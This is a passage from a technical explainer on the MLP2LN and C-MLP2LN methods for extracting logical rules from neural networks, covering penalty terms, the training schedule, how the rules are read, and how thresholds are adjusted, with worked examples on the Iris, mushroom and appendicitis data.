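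If the penalty were strong from the beginning, it would determine which inputs the network uses before the data could. Most networks start with small random weights, and the penalty would pull any below 0.577 to zero. MLP2LN therefore starts with λ₂ = 0 and adds the penalty once training on the data has separated useful weights from useless ones.

Even then, the data can keep a weight at an intermediate value. Between 0 and 1, the penalty's pull towards 0 is at most 0.20λ₂, and its pull towards 1 is at most 0.28λ₂. With λ₂ = 0.01, a gradient of 0.003 from the data is enough to move a weight over the penalty's peak in either direction. As λ₂ grows, fewer weights stay at intermediate values.

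Large weights cause the opposite difficulty, because the gradient grows with the fifth power of W. For W = 13 and λ₂ = 0.001, the gradient is about 1,100. With a learning rate of 0.1, a single step would move the weight from 13 to about −98, and the next would move it much farther. At these settings, the penalty alone makes a weight above about 9 diverge. A weight of 4.3 would fall by 0.41 in the first step and then approach 1 gradually. With β = 3, a weight of 4.3 makes the border as sharp as a weight of 13 does with β = 1. Raising the slope before introducing the integer-weight penalty lets the weights become small enough for the penalty to work.

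### Both penalties at once

Duch and colleagues do not analyse how the two penalties interact, but a short calculation shows what happens to a weight that the data leave free. Adding the two gradients and setting the sum to zero gives

λ₁W + λ₂W(W² − 1)(3W² − 1) = 0

One solution is W = 0. For the others, dividing by λ₂W and writing r for λ₁/λ₂ gives 3W⁴ − 4W² + 1 + r = 0, so

W² = (2 ± √(1 − 3r)) / 3

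The plus sign gives the minimum near 1, and the minus sign gives the maximum that separates it from 0. These two points are distinct when r = λ₁/λ₂ is below 1/3 and merge into a flat point at W = 0.816 when r equals 1/3. For larger r, the only minimum is W = 0. A non-zero weight can therefore be stable without support from the data only if λ₁ is less than a third of λ₂.

| λ₁/λ₂ | Ridge | Non-zero minimum |
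|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.577 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.623 | 0.972 |
| 0.2 | 0.675 | 0.937 |
| 0.3 | 0.749 | 0.879 |
| above 1/3 | none | none |

MLP2LN introduces the integer-weight penalty at the same strength that weight decay had at the end of pruning. If decay stayed on, r would equal 1, and the two penalties together would pull every remaining weight towards zero, opposed only by the fit to the data. Switching decay off restores the minima at exactly ±1.

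The weights can also approach integers with decay left on, provided decay is weak compared with the other penalty. For a minimum within 0.05 of ±1, the tolerance that Duch and colleagues accept, λ₂ must be about six times λ₁. Setting λ₁ to zero is the simplest option, and it leaves one fewer penalty strength to adjust.

### The training schedule

The schedule below combines the procedure of Duch and colleagues with details from Duch's *Understanding the data*. It applies to one neuron or to a few trained together.

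1. Start with λ₁ = 10⁻⁵, λ₂ = 0 and β = 1, and train as long as the error decreases.
2. Multiply λ₁ by ten, add 1 to β and train further. Repeat this until an increase in λ₁ makes the error jump, typically by more than a factor of five.
3. Reduce λ₁ again until the error returns to its previous level, and train until the weights settle.
4. Delete all connections with weights between −0.1 and 0.1.
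5. Set λ₂ to the value of λ₁, and λ₁ to zero. Train while slowly increasing λ₂ and β, until every weight is within 0.05 of 0, +1 or −1.
6. Round the weights to these integers and set β to about 1000 or more.

Each increase in decay removes connections that contribute little, until the jump in step 2 shows that decay has begun to remove connections the network needs. Because β rises together with λ₁, the penalty's effect on the borders grows more slowly than its effect on useless weights. By the formula above, the combinations in the first four rounds limit sharpness as much as decay of 1, 2.5, 11 and 63 times 10⁻⁵ would at β = 1, while the penalty on a weight that the data do not support still increases tenfold each time.

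The cut-off of 0.1 makes sense for R-units, whose inputs lie between 0 and 1, because deleting a connection below the cut-off can change the weighted sum by at most 0.1. For a raw length measurement, the effect of the cut-off would depend on the unit, since a weight of 0.5 per centimetre becomes 0.05 per millimetre. Deletion is also permanent, so if decay removes an input that would have become useful only in combination with another, relaxing the penalty later cannot restore it.

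The largest acceptable λ₁ determines how simple the result is. Duch and colleagues recommend making λ₁ as large as possible for a rough description with few rules, and smaller for a more accurate network with more rules. They find the limit by trial and say that a few experiments are enough. By the end of training, λ₂ is always larger than the highest value λ₁ reached. They note that training can slow down on some data and require experimentation, so the procedure is not completely automatic.

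In step 5, the slope β has to rise because the weights fall. At a fixed slope, reducing a weight from 4.3 to 1 makes the border more than four times as soft. Raising β from 3 to 13 would be just enough to compensate. The steeper slope then keeps the border sharp without large weights, so the weights can take values that a person can read.

### The Iris run

Duch and colleagues followed one network on the Iris data through these stages, using a learning rate of 0.1 in the first three. An epoch is one pass through all the training examples.

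| Epochs so far | β | λ₁ | λ₂ | Largest weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0 | about 4 |
| 100 | 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0 | not given |
| 400 | 1 | 10⁻⁵ | 0 | about 13 |
| 600 | 3 | 10⁻³ | 0 | not given |
| 800 | not given | 0 | 10⁻² | not given |
| final network | 10,000 | – | – | 1 |

By the final stage, the contour lines of the network's output have merged. Sepal length and sepal width have lost all their connections, and only the versicolor neuron still needs a complete L-unit.

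The settings fit the schedule, with two tenfold increases taking λ₁ from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻³ while β goes from 1 to 3, and a final λ₂ ten times the highest λ₁. The effect of decay varied greatly between stages. Each update subtracts ηλ₁W from a weight, which is a millionth of W with the initial settings. Even with an update after every flower, 400 epochs would remove only 6% of a weight that the data did not support, so the first stage is mostly ordinary training. With λ₁ = 10⁻³ and the same learning rate, 200 epochs of updates after every flower would reduce an unsupported weight of 1 to 0.05, which is below the cut-off. With only one update per epoch, the weight would shrink by just 2%, so decay could prune this network only if it acted much more often than that.

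The run illustrates the transition but does not test the claimed benefit of lifting decay. The largest weight grew while decay was still on, so its growth is not evidence for switching decay off. Duch and colleagues report no parallel run with decay left on to the end, and no published experiment appears to make this comparison.

On Iris, such a control run might well have produced the same rules. Keeping λ₁ at 10⁻³ with λ₂ = 10⁻² gives a ratio of 0.1, which puts the non-zero minimum at 0.972. This is within 0.05 of 1, the tolerance used, so rounding would have removed the difference. A more informative test would use data on which pruning needs a strong λ₁, or start the last phase with λ₂ equal to λ₁ and keep both penalties active.

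### Penalties that spare large weights

Duch and colleagues themselves suspected that squared decay might not be the best choice, since it presses hardest on the weights that should survive. As an alternative they proposed

(λ₁/2) Σ W² / (1 + W²)

For small weights this penalty is almost the same as ordinary decay, but for large ones it levels off, so no single weight can contribute more than λ₁/2. Its gradient is λ₁W/(1 + W²)². Ishikawa used a third penalty, the sum of the absolute values of the weights. The next table compares how strongly each penalty pulls weights towards zero at λ₁ = 1.

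| Weight | Squared | Absolute value | Saturating |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 1 | 0.098 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.32 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 4 | 1 | 0.014 |
| 13 | 13 | 1 | 0.00045 |

The saturating penalty barely pulls a weight of 13 towards zero. It also leaves more room for non-zero weights when combined with the integer-weight penalty. The same calculation as before shows that a non-zero minimum exists as long as λ₁ is below about 0.96λ₂, instead of a third of λ₂. Full-strength decay would still be slightly too strong at the start of the last phase, but a small reduction would be enough.

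The penalties also differ when two inputs carry the same information, as petal length and petal width partly do. Suppose a total weight of 4 is needed and either input can supply it. Squared decay is lower when the inputs share the weight equally, because 2² + 2² is half of 4². Sharing keeps both connections and adds a condition to the rule. The absolute-value penalty is the same either way. The saturating penalty is lower for a single connection (0.94) than for two (1.6), but for a total below 1.41 it is lower when the weight is shared. The integer-weight penalty can break such a tie later, since it is positive for two weights of 0.5 and zero for a 1 and a 0.

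A penalty that levels off can be harder to minimise. Saito and Nakano, in *Second-order Learning Algorithm with Squared Penalty Term*, compared such a penalty with squared and absolute-value penalties on an artificial regression problem. They trained networks with five hidden units on thirty noisy points from a curve, running each of twenty penalty strengths twenty times. All three penalties improved predictions on new points when the strength was suitable. Under a second-order method, which uses the curvature of the error to choose its steps, the penalty that levels off was the least stable and often got stuck in poor local minima. The absolute-value penalty failed to converge when it was strong, because its gradient changes sign abruptly at zero. The squared penalty made training much faster.

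Part of the reason is that the saturating penalty curves downwards for weights above 0.577. Saito and Nakano found this penalty more stable with ordinary backpropagation, which MLP2LN uses, so their result is only a mild warning for MLP2LN. They also measured prediction on just one small problem and did not extract any rules. In *Understanding the data*, Duch says the choice of penalty makes little difference in practice, but he gives no figures.

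The tutorial also mentions that the slope need not increase if the penalty prunes the network but leaves the surviving weights large, because large weights sharpen the borders just as a steeper slope would. However, these weights may be unequal, in which case a reader cannot treat them as equal votes for or against a class.

Duch and colleagues also suggest using unequal weights in a hybrid system that applies logical rules where these are adequate and more complicated borders elsewhere. After pruning, one can add a term based on σ(W + 1) − σ(W − 1), which is greatest at W = 0 and approaches zero for large weights of either sign. This term pushes the surviving weights away from zero without fixing them at ±1. Unequal weights offer no benefit for crisp rules, since the slopes eventually become infinitely steep.

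### Simpler integer penalties

The integer-weight penalty is a polynomial of the sixth degree, which is what makes it so violent for large weights. The group's 2001 paper lists three alternatives of lower order with minima at the same places:

- third order: |W| · |W² − 1|
- second order: |W| + |W² − 1|
- first order: |W − 1| + |W| + |W + 1| − |W − ½| − |W + ½| − 1

The last of these is the distance from W to the nearest of −1, 0 and +1. At W = 13 and strength 1, the gradients are 506, 27 and 1, compared with 1.1 million for the original. With a learning rate of 0.1 and a strength of 0.01, even the third-order version would change the weight by only about 0.5 per step, which largely removes the danger of divergence.

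The original penalty's pull fades as a weight approaches an integer, whereas the pull of the alternatives stays the same size and reverses when the weight crosses the integer. The weight can therefore jump back and forth, but with these settings the jumps are at most about 0.003, far below the tolerance of 0.05. The second- and first-order versions also move the ridge from 0.577 to 0.5, so a weight goes to whichever integer is nearer.

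### Ishikawa's forgetting and the relaxed lasso

Ishikawa's structural learning with forgetting had already separated pruning from the final fit. *A New Method to Prune the Neural Network* (Wan, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2000) summarises it in three stages. The first adds λ Σ |W| to the squared error, so that each step shrinks every weight by ηλ, whatever its size. With ηλ = 0.0001, a weight of 1 that the error gradient does not maintain reaches zero after 10,000 steps. Squared decay takes 23,000 steps to reduce it to 0.1 and never reduces it to zero.

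The second stage adds a penalty on the outputs of the hidden neurons:

c Σ min(h, 1 − h)

where h is a hidden neuron's output and c the strength. It is zero when every output is 0 or 1 and greatest when an output is 0.5. This serves the same purpose as the steep slopes of MLP2LN but acts only on the training examples. A new flower may still produce an intermediate output, since nothing forces the neuron to be steep where there are no data. Ishikawa's method skips this stage when the desired outputs are not binary.

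In the third stage, called selective forgetting, the penalty applies only to weights smaller than a threshold θ. Larger weights no longer decay and can adjust to the data, which lowers the squared error. This is the same idea as lifting decay in MLP2LN, except that small weights are still penalised. In his later method of successive regularisation, Ishikawa relaxes the penalty over several rounds, so that exceptions can appear once additional connections are penalised less.

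Wan and colleagues compared forgetting with their own pruning method and with RPROP, a fast training procedure without a penalty, on the Iris data, averaging five trials for each setting. With very few or very many training flowers, all three generalised about equally well. Between these extremes (9 to 90 flowers for a network with four hidden units), both pruning methods were more accurate than RPROP on new flowers and left far fewer active connections. These results support pruning on moderately small samples, but they do not show how much selective forgetting contributed, because Wan and colleagues compared only whole methods and did not test them with individual stages removed.

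Statisticians face the same conflict in linear regression. The lasso, which Robert Tibshirani introduced in 1996, adds the absolute values of the coefficients to the squared error. This sets some coefficients to exactly zero, so the lasso selects variables as well as estimating their effects. When the variables are uncorrelated and suitably scaled, it moves every least-squares estimate towards zero by the same amount, λ, and stops at zero. Suppose one variable has an estimate of 3 and another, which is pure noise, has an estimate of 0.8. Removing the noise variable requires λ = 0.8, but this also reduces the useful coefficient to 2.2.

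Nicolai Meinshausen's relaxed lasso of 2007 uses two parameters instead of one. The first, λ, selects the variables. The second, φ, between 0 and 1, reduces the penalty to φλ when the selected variables are refitted. In the example, the useful coefficient is 2.2 when φ = 1, which is the ordinary lasso. It rises to 2.8 when φ = 0.25 and returns to 3 in the limit of φ = 0. The noise variable stays out in every case. One normally chooses both parameters by testing how well the model predicts data left out of the fit.

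MLP2LN resembles the relaxed lasso with φ = 0, since it removes the decay completely after selection. But the relaxed lasso uses its second fit to recover the sizes of the coefficients, while MLP2LN forces every remaining weight to ±1, so its later training can freely estimate only the thresholds. Results on the relaxed lasso therefore support separating selection from fitting in general, but they do not show that removing the decay improves the rules of a logical network.

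A more direct solution is to penalise the number of connections, regardless of their size. The saturating penalty approaches this for large weights, since it penalises each of them nearly equally. *(Sometimes) Less is More* (Bergamin, Confalonieri and Aiolli, 2025) uses a smooth approximation of such a count, known as L0 regularisation, in a more recent logic-based network.

### Why training stalls at steep slopes

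The slope cannot simply start at 1000, because a step function gives backpropagation nothing to work with. The weight changes of a neuron contain the factor βF(1 − F), where F is its output. The following values are for a neuron with a weight of 1, at two distances from its border:

| Distance from the border | β = 1 | β = 10 | β = 100 | β = 1000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 cm | 0.25 | 2.35 | 0.66 | 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ |
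| 0.5 cm | 0.24 | 0.07 | 2 × 10⁻²⁰ | 7 × 10⁻²¹⁵ |

With β = 1, both flowers contribute almost equally. With β = 100, only the nearer one still has an effect, and with β = 1000, neither does. The nearest possible measurements to the petal-width border at 1.66 cm are 1.6 and 1.7 cm, 0.06 and 0.04 cm away, so at this slope no flower in the data can move the border. Even a misclassified flower has practically no gradient if it is far from a steep border, although its error is the largest possible.

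The number of useful flowers, those with outputs between 0.1 and 0.9, is inversely proportional to the slope β. If 100 flowers were spread evenly over the 2.4 cm range of petal widths, about 61 would be useful at β = 3, about 18 at β = 10, about two at β = 100 and usually none at β = 1000.

Training also becomes erratic before it stops. A flower on the border has F = 0.5, so with β = 100 and a learning rate of 0.1, it changes the threshold in a single step by 0.1 · 0.5 · 100/4 = 1.25, which is half the range of petal widths. The learning rate would have to fall as the slope rises, but then the few flowers still close enough to the border to affect it would move it very slowly.

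A different error function solves part of the problem. Duch notes in *Understanding the data* that the method also works with an error based on entropy. For an output neuron, the usual version of that error removes the factor F(1 − F) from the gradient, leaving β(y − F), so a misclassified flower keeps its full influence however far it is from the decision border. But the gradients of the hidden neurons, including the L-units that contain the thresholds, still have the factor βh(1 − h) and still vanish when those neurons are steep. Duch also considered searching for good weights without gradients, but reported poor results so far and called for more experiments.

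The schedule avoids most of the difficulty by bringing the weights to 0 or ±1 at moderate slopes, while enough flowers still influence them, and raising the slope β to 1000 or more only when there is nothing left to train. Later networks that anneal toward discrete values face the same timing problem. If progress becomes too slow before the thresholds are good enough, Duch and colleagues advise stopping the training, reading off the rules and adjusting their intervals without the network.

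## Building the network neuron by neuron and reading its rules

The training schedule turns a single neuron into a logical operation, but many classes need more than one neuron. C-MLP2LN, the constructive version of the method, adds neurons one at a time and repeats the schedule for each. The user reads the rules of each neuron before training the next.

### The constructive loop

In Duch and colleagues' method, the user chooses a class, for example virginica, and creates one R-unit for it. Once pruning and the penalties have brought the weights to 0 or ±1, the user writes down the rules that the neuron computes. The user then freezes its weights, adds a second R-unit for the same class and trains it on the remaining data. When the class is finished, the user repeats the process for the next one. The network grows with each new neuron and shrinks when pruning deletes the connections that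 neuron does not need.

As long as a class has only one R-unit, that neuron also serves as its output neuron. If there are several, a separate output neuron adds up their outputs:

F = S₁h₁ + S₂h₂ + …

Each S is +1 or −1, and the sum is not passed through a sigmoid function. A neuron with S = +1 adds rules to the class, so the complete description joins the rules from these neurons with OR.

The remaining data must include flowers of other species as well as those the first neuron missed, because a neuron trained only on the missed flowers would minimize its error by always outputting 1. Training on this mix may work because the frozen neurons stay in the network, so the error that reaches the new neuron is y − F, the part they do not yet account for. This error is zero for a flower they already classify correctly, as long as the new neuron stays inactive, but it is 1 for a virginica they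 missed, which pushes the new neuron to become active.

If training measures the error at the output neuron, adding the outputs discourages overlap between neurons of the same class, although an OR would allow it. When two neurons both cover a flower, F is 2 instead of 1, and the squared error is as large as for a missed flower.

### Why general rules come first

According to Duch and colleagues, the first neuron for a class learns the pattern that covers the most cases. The squared error makes this likely. Suppose 40 objects of a class share one pattern, three others share a different one, and no single neuron can cover both groups. When the slope is gentle, all 43 objects influence the weights, and the 40 shift them in roughly the same direction, so the neuron normally learns the common pattern. Once that neuron is frozen, the 40 objects no longer contribute an error, and the next neuron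 can learn the rarer pattern. Rule-learning programs without neural networks often work similarly, setting aside the objects that one rule covers before looking for the next.

In their 1997 Houston paper, Duch and colleagues reported four rules that together classify all 8,124 mushrooms in the dataset correctly. The first rule, which concerns smell, classifies 98.52% of them correctly and leaves 120 errors. The second rule corrects 72 of these errors, the third 40 and the fourth 8.

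Training tends to follow this order but does not always, because it starts from random weights and can settle on a less common pattern. Freezing also makes the procedure greedy, because an earlier neuron cannot change even if a later rule makes part of its rule unnecessary.

Some classes have no pattern that a single neuron can learn. When training converges too slowly, Duch and colleagues add a second R-unit, or in rare cases more, and train the units together. Some of the Monk problems, a set of artificial tests, require training neurons together. The user can also build an existing rule into the network as a neuron. The rule may be only partly correct, since training can refine it.

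One class may need no neuron if it serves as the default for objects that no rule covers. *Extraction of logical rules from training data using backpropagation networks*, an early account of the method by Duch, Adamczak and Grabczewski, reported three rules for the Iris data with 98.7% accuracy. The Houston paper reported the same accuracy with two rules, probably because it left one species as the default. A default shortens the description, but it assigns a class even to objects unlike anything in the training data.

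### Reading AND and OR from the threshold

After training, the weights show which conditions matter, and the threshold determines how they combine. An example in *Understanding the data* uses the twelve true-or-false inputs from the histograms, three for each measurement. Training for 1,000 epochs leaves two connections per species, all with a weight of +1:

| Species | Remaining inputs | Threshold | Rule |
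|---|---|---|---|
| setosa | petal length small, petal width small | 1 | either one |
| versicolor | petal length medium, petal width medium | 2 | both |
| virginica | petal length large, petal width large | 1 | either one |

These logic neurons have whole-number thresholds, so a neuron must count as active when its sum reaches the threshold. If the sum had to exceed the threshold, the versicolor neuron could never be active, because its threshold is 2 and its sum is at most 2 with inputs of 0 and 1. Logistic neurons would need slightly lower thresholds. Any threshold between 0 and 1 gives OR, and any threshold between 1 and 2 gives AND, so an R-unit's exact threshold does not matter for reading the rules, unlike the biases of the L-units.

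The virginica with a petal 4.5 cm long and 1.7 cm wide has medium petal length and, with the border for large widths at 1.65 cm, large petal width. The versicolor and virginica neurons both have a sum of 1, which is enough to activate only the virginica neuron. Of the nine possible combinations of petal length and width, seven activate exactly one neuron. The other two, small length with large width and large length with small width, activate both the setosa and virginica neurons.

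The rule a neuron represents depends on how its inputs are coded as well as on its threshold. If false is −1 instead of 0, two weights of +1 give sums of −2, 0 and 2. OR then needs a threshold between −2 and 0, and AND needs one between 0 and 2. A threshold of 1.5 means AND under both codings, but a threshold of 0.5 means OR when false is 0 and AND when false is −1.

A weight of −1 means that the input is evidence against the class. If inputs are coded as 0 or 1, a neuron with a weight of +1 on *a*, a weight of −1 on *b* and a threshold of 0.5 computes "*a* AND NOT *b*".

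### Exceptions as negative output weights

A general rule may also cover objects from other classes. For such an object, the desired output is 0 but the frozen neurons give 1, so y − F is −1. A new neuron with S = −1 can correct this error by activating, which lowers the sum from 1 to 0. Duch and colleagues describe these neurons as exceptions that cancel errors of earlier, overly general rules.

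A class to which an object belongs when exactly one of two conditions holds needs such an exception. No single neuron can represent it, but two neurons with the same weights, +1 on both conditions, can:

| *a* | *b* | First neuron (threshold 1, S = +1) | Second neuron (threshold 2, S = −1) | Sum F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| false | false | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| true | false | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| false | true | 1 | 0 | 1 |
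| true | true | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The first neuron contributes the general rule "*a* OR *b*", and the second removes the case in which both hold.

Restricting the weights to 0 and ±1 makes exceptions necessary more often. An ordinary neuron can compute the rule "*a*, unless both *b* and *c* hold" with weights of 2, −1 and −1 and a threshold of 0.5. With weights of +1, −1 and −1, the sum is 0 both when *a* and *b* are true and *c* is false, and when all three are false. The neuron should be active in the first case and inactive in the second, so no threshold works. C-MLP2LN instead needs one neuron for *a* and a second, with S = −1, for "*b* AND *c*". The extra neuron makes the exception a separate rule, which may well be easier to read than a weight of 2.

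A person reading the finished rules would check the exceptions first and apply the general rules only if no exception applies. But if two general neurons and one exception neuron are active for the same object, the sum is 1 + 1 − 1 = 1, and the network accepts an object that the reader would reject. The two interpretations agree only when the general rules do not overlap on the exception. Describing the network exactly therefore requires checking combinations of hidden neurons as well as combinations of inputs.

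### A neuron with seven connections

Weights of 0 and ±1 do not make a neuron easy to read if many connections remain. The group's 2001 paper contains a neuron for setosa with seven non-zero weights and a threshold of 2. Its inputs are the same twelve conditions as before, but true is now +1 and false −1. A small petal width, for example, sets the three width inputs to +1, −1 and −1. With weights of +1, −1 and −1, the contribution is 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. The contributions of all the values are:

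| Measurement | Weights on small, medium, large | If small | If medium | If large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepal length x₁ | +1, 0, 0 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Sepal width x₂ | 0, 0, +1 | −1 | −1 | +1 |
| Petal length x₃ | +1, −1, 0 | +2 | −2 | 0 |
| Petal width x₄ | +1, −1, −1 | +3 | −1 | −1 |

Four measurements with three values each make 81 combinations. Medium and large sepal lengths contribute the same amount, as do small and medium sepal widths, and medium and large petal widths. This leaves 2 · 2 · 3 · 2 = 24 cases. The next table lists their sums, with petal length first and petal width second in the column headings.

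| Sepals | small, small | large, small | medium, small | small, not small | large, not small | medium, not small |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| x₁ small, x₂ large | 7 | 5 | 3 | 3 | 1 | −1 |
| x₁ small, x₂ not large | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| x₁ not small, x₂ large | 5 | 3 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −3 |
| x₁ not small, x₂ not large | 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −5 |

All the sums are odd, so none equals the threshold of 2. The neuron is active in the nine cases where the sum is at least 3.

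The 2001 paper prints four conjunctions for this neuron, which cover eight of the nine cases. Together they are equivalent to:

- x₃ small AND x₄ small
- x₁ small AND x₂ large AND x₃ small
- x₁ small AND x₃ large AND x₄ small
- x₂ large AND x₃ large AND x₄ small

The missing case has a small sepal length, large sepal width, medium petal length and small petal width. Its sum is 1 + 1 − 2 + 3 = 3, so the neuron is active, but none of the four conjunctions holds. A fifth conjunction, "x₁ small AND x₂ large AND x₄ small", completes the description. All five are needed, because each covers at least one case that the others do not.

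The omission has no effect on accuracy, since no flower in the Iris data has a petal of medium length and small width. Every setosa has small petal length and small petal width, and no other flower has either, so the first conjunction alone separates setosa from the other species as well as all five do. The other four describe how the neuron would classify flowers that do not occur in the data. They are side effects of weights that training left in place and provide no information about irises.

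Joining the two petal conditions with AND or with OR fits the data equally well. The pruned setosa neuron in *Understanding the data* uses OR, while the first conjunction here uses AND. The results would differ only for a flower that satisfies exactly one of the conditions, and the sample contains no such flower.

The neuron with seven connections has a shorter description if the reader accepts a score instead of IF-THEN rules. Replacing each ±1 input u by 2v − 1, where v is 0 or 1, gives

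Σ Wu = 2 Σ Wv − Σ W

The seven weights add up to 1, so the condition Σ Wu > 2 becomes Σ Wv > 1.5. A flower gets one point each for a small sepal length, large sepal width, small petal length and small petal width. It loses a point for a medium petal length and another for a petal width that is not small. The neuron is active if the total is at least 2. This score is exact and includes the ninth case, but the reader still has to work out which combinations are sufficient.

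### How pruning keeps the search small

Finding a neuron's rules means searching the combinations of its inputs for those that activate it. A neuron with N connections has up to 2^N combinations, so each connection that survives pruning doubles the search. Two connections give four combinations, which are easy to check by hand. Seven give 128, or 24 after the simplifications used above, and it is already easy to miss one. The 22 attributes of the mushroom data become 118 true-or-false inputs, which give up to about 3 × 10³⁵ combinations. Many of these are impossible, since a mushroom has only one smell, for example, but an exhaustive search would still be infeasible without pruning.

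Integer weights make the search easier. When all the non-zero weights are ±1, inputs with the same weight are interchangeable, so only the number of true conditions with each weight matters. With 0/1 coding, p positive weights and q negative weights, there are at most (p + 1)(q + 1) pairs of counts to check. For ten positive weights and no negative ones, that means 11 cases instead of 1,024. This shortcut does not work for arbitrary weights, so methods for ordinary trained networks need other ways to limit the search.

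But an easy search can still produce a long list of rules. If the ten-input neuron has a threshold of 5, its rule is "at least five of the ten conditions are true". Written as separate conjunctions, this becomes 252 rules with five conditions each. Pruning the same neuron to two inputs leaves at most two conjunctions, whatever the threshold. Removing connections therefore improves readability more than rounding their weights does.

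### Choosing between simple and accurate rules

A rough calculation shows how the strength of weight decay, λ₁, trades accuracy for simplicity. A connection with weight W adds λ₁W²/2 to the cost function. Changing the output for one object from completely wrong to completely right lowers the squared error by ½. The connection is therefore worth keeping if it corrects more than

λ₁W²

objects. For a weight of 4, about the largest weight early in the Iris run, this number is 0.016 at λ₁ = 0.001, 1.6 at λ₁ = 0.1 and 16 at λ₁ = 1. At the lowest setting, even a condition that corrects a single flower pays for itself, so decay removes only connections that contribute almost nothing. At the highest, a condition has to be useful for a sizeable group.

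These numbers apply if the error is a sum over all the objects, as Duch and colleagues write it, though they also call it a mean. If a program divides the sum by the 150 irises, the required number of flowers is 150 times larger, or 2.4 at λ₁ = 0.001. A value of λ₁ that works in one program or for one dataset may therefore be far too strong or too weak for another, which is a good reason to find it by experiment, as Duch and colleagues do.

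The user can repeat the training at several decay settings and compare the resulting sets of rules. The number of neurons is a second control, since decay limits the conditions within each neuron but does not determine when to stop adding neurons.

The appendicitis data illustrate the decision. They contain eight test results for 106 patients, 88 with acute appendicitis and 18 with other problems. Always answering "appendicitis" would be right for 83% of them. Duch and colleagues obtained two rules from a single neuron, which joins them by OR:

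MNEA > 6650 OR MBAP > 12

where MNEA and MBAP are two of the test results. This classifies 91.5% of the patients correctly, or 97 of the 106. A second neuron supplied two further rules. One covers two patients and the other only one, so together they could raise the number of correct answers to at most 100. Duch and colleagues think that such rules more likely reflect noise than rare cases that would interest an expert.

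Rules of this kind are easy to find by chance. Suppose one of the tests were unrelated to the diagnosis. Sorting the 106 patients by its result gives 105 pairs of neighbours. The probability that both patients in a pair belong to the 18 without appendicitis is (18/106) · (17/105), so we would expect about three such pairs. An interval around any of them is a rule that covers two patients and makes no errors. Eight unrelated tests would give about 23 such rules. A rule that correctly classifies dozens of patients is hard to explain by chance.

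In the 2000 paper, Duch and colleagues propose stopping when every object is correctly classified or when the number of rules rises sharply, for example when each newly classified object requires one or more rules. Taken literally, this example would allow the second appendicitis neuron, which needs only two rules for three patients. But they judge those rules more strictly, and report that the best balance between the number of rules and the error on new cases usually comes from keeping only the rules that cover many cases.

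The Houston paper of 1997 used separate test data instead and stopped adding rules when new ones no longer increased the number of correct answers on that data. This checks for overfitting more directly, but the test data then influences the choice of rules, so accuracy on it is too optimistic an estimate of accuracy on new cases. A fair estimate needs a third set of data not used for training or stopping, which is hard to set aside with only 106 patients.

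Duch and colleagues suggest looking for rules of similar accuracy that use other measurements, rather than adding neurons for one or two patients. Retraining from different random weights can produce such rules. For appendicitis, another run gave "WBC1 > 8400 OR MBAP ≥ 42", where WBC1 is a third test result. This is correct for 95 patients, two fewer than the first set. The border for MBAP moved from 12 to 42 when it was paired with a different test, so neither value is a general border between high and low MBAP. Because the two sets are almost equally accurate, the choice between them can depend on which tests are cheaper or make more medical sense.

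## Adjusting the thresholds and recovering probabilities

Rules read off a C-MLP2LN network usually need some correction. Some contain spurious conditions that have no effect on the data, and some thresholds lie wherever they happened to be when training slowed down. Duch and colleagues correct the rules directly, without going back to the network, because by then the slopes are too steep for backpropagation and the network's squared error ignores how many objects get no answer, which matters to users of the rules. This stage needs only a list of rules, so it works just as well on rules from a decision tree.

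### Wrong answers and refusals

A set of crisp rules without a default class can leave an object unclassified. Duch and colleagues choose the ends of all the intervals to minimise

E = γ × (wrong predictions) − (correct predictions)

An unclassified object counts as neither correct nor wrong. For n objects, the minimum of E is −n, which occurs when every prediction is correct. The parameter γ sets how many correct predictions are needed to offset one wrong prediction.

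The two Iris rule sets from Duch's tutorial show the effect. The first classifies all 150 flowers and gets 147 right, so its cost is 3γ − 147. The second makes no errors but leaves 11 flowers unclassified, so its cost is −139 whatever the value of γ. The first set therefore has the lower cost when γ is below 8/3, and the second when γ is above it. For example, the costs are −144 and −139 at γ = 1, and −138 and −139 at γ = 3.

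The same trade-off applies to a single object. If its most likely class has probability p, giving that answer changes the cost on average by γ(1 − p) − p. Answering therefore lowers the cost only when

p > γ / (1 + γ)

For γ = 1 this means any probability above 50%, and for γ = 9 any probability above 90%. At γ = 8/3 the limit is 8/11, which is the share of virginicas among the 11 disputed flowers.

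A large γ makes the rules reliable on the data used to adjust them, but they may be less reliable on new data. Even if someone had fixed the cautious rules before seeing any flowers, 139 correct answers out of 139 would still be compatible with an error rate of about 2% on new flowers. The formula also gives all errors the same weight, although missing a disease is often worse than a false alarm.

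The cost E also helps to find spurious conditions. If deleting a condition leaves E unchanged, there is no reason in the data to keep it. For example, E stays the same when either condition is deleted from the setosa rule "petal length small AND petal width small".

Duch and colleagues alternate between extracting rules and adjusting intervals until the rules stop changing. Only then do they take measurement errors into account.

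### Brittle thresholds

The number of errors is a poor guide to exactly where a threshold should go. For the thirty irises printed in the tutorial, any petal-length threshold between setosa and the other species, such as 1.75 cm or 2.5 cm, gives the same E. But a threshold of 1.75 cm would misclassify a setosa with a petal slightly longer than those in the sample. Duch and colleagues expect such brittle rules to do badly in cross-validation, which tests rules on data held back from training.

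The cost function is also hard to minimise. It stays constant while a threshold moves between two neighbouring data values and jumps when the threshold passes one, so it has no useful gradient. With three thresholds and 60 possible positions for each, a program can try all 216,000 combinations, but ten thresholds give 6 × 10¹⁷ combinations. In their 1999 paper, Duch and colleagues therefore used global minimisation methods, which need no gradient and are designed to avoid getting stuck in local minima.

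### From a measurement to a probability

Both difficulties become smaller if the rules take account of measurement error. Instead of treating a recorded value x as exact, Duch and colleagues replace it with a Gaussian distribution, the familiar bell curve, centred on x with standard deviation s. A condition such as "x is above a" then holds with a certain probability, the share of the bell curve that lies above a. The logistic function approximates this share closely:

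p(x above a) ≈ σ(β(x − a)), with β = 2.4 / (√2 · s) ≈ 1.7 / s

Here σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), and β is written separately. For a condition of the form "x is below a", the difference changes sign.

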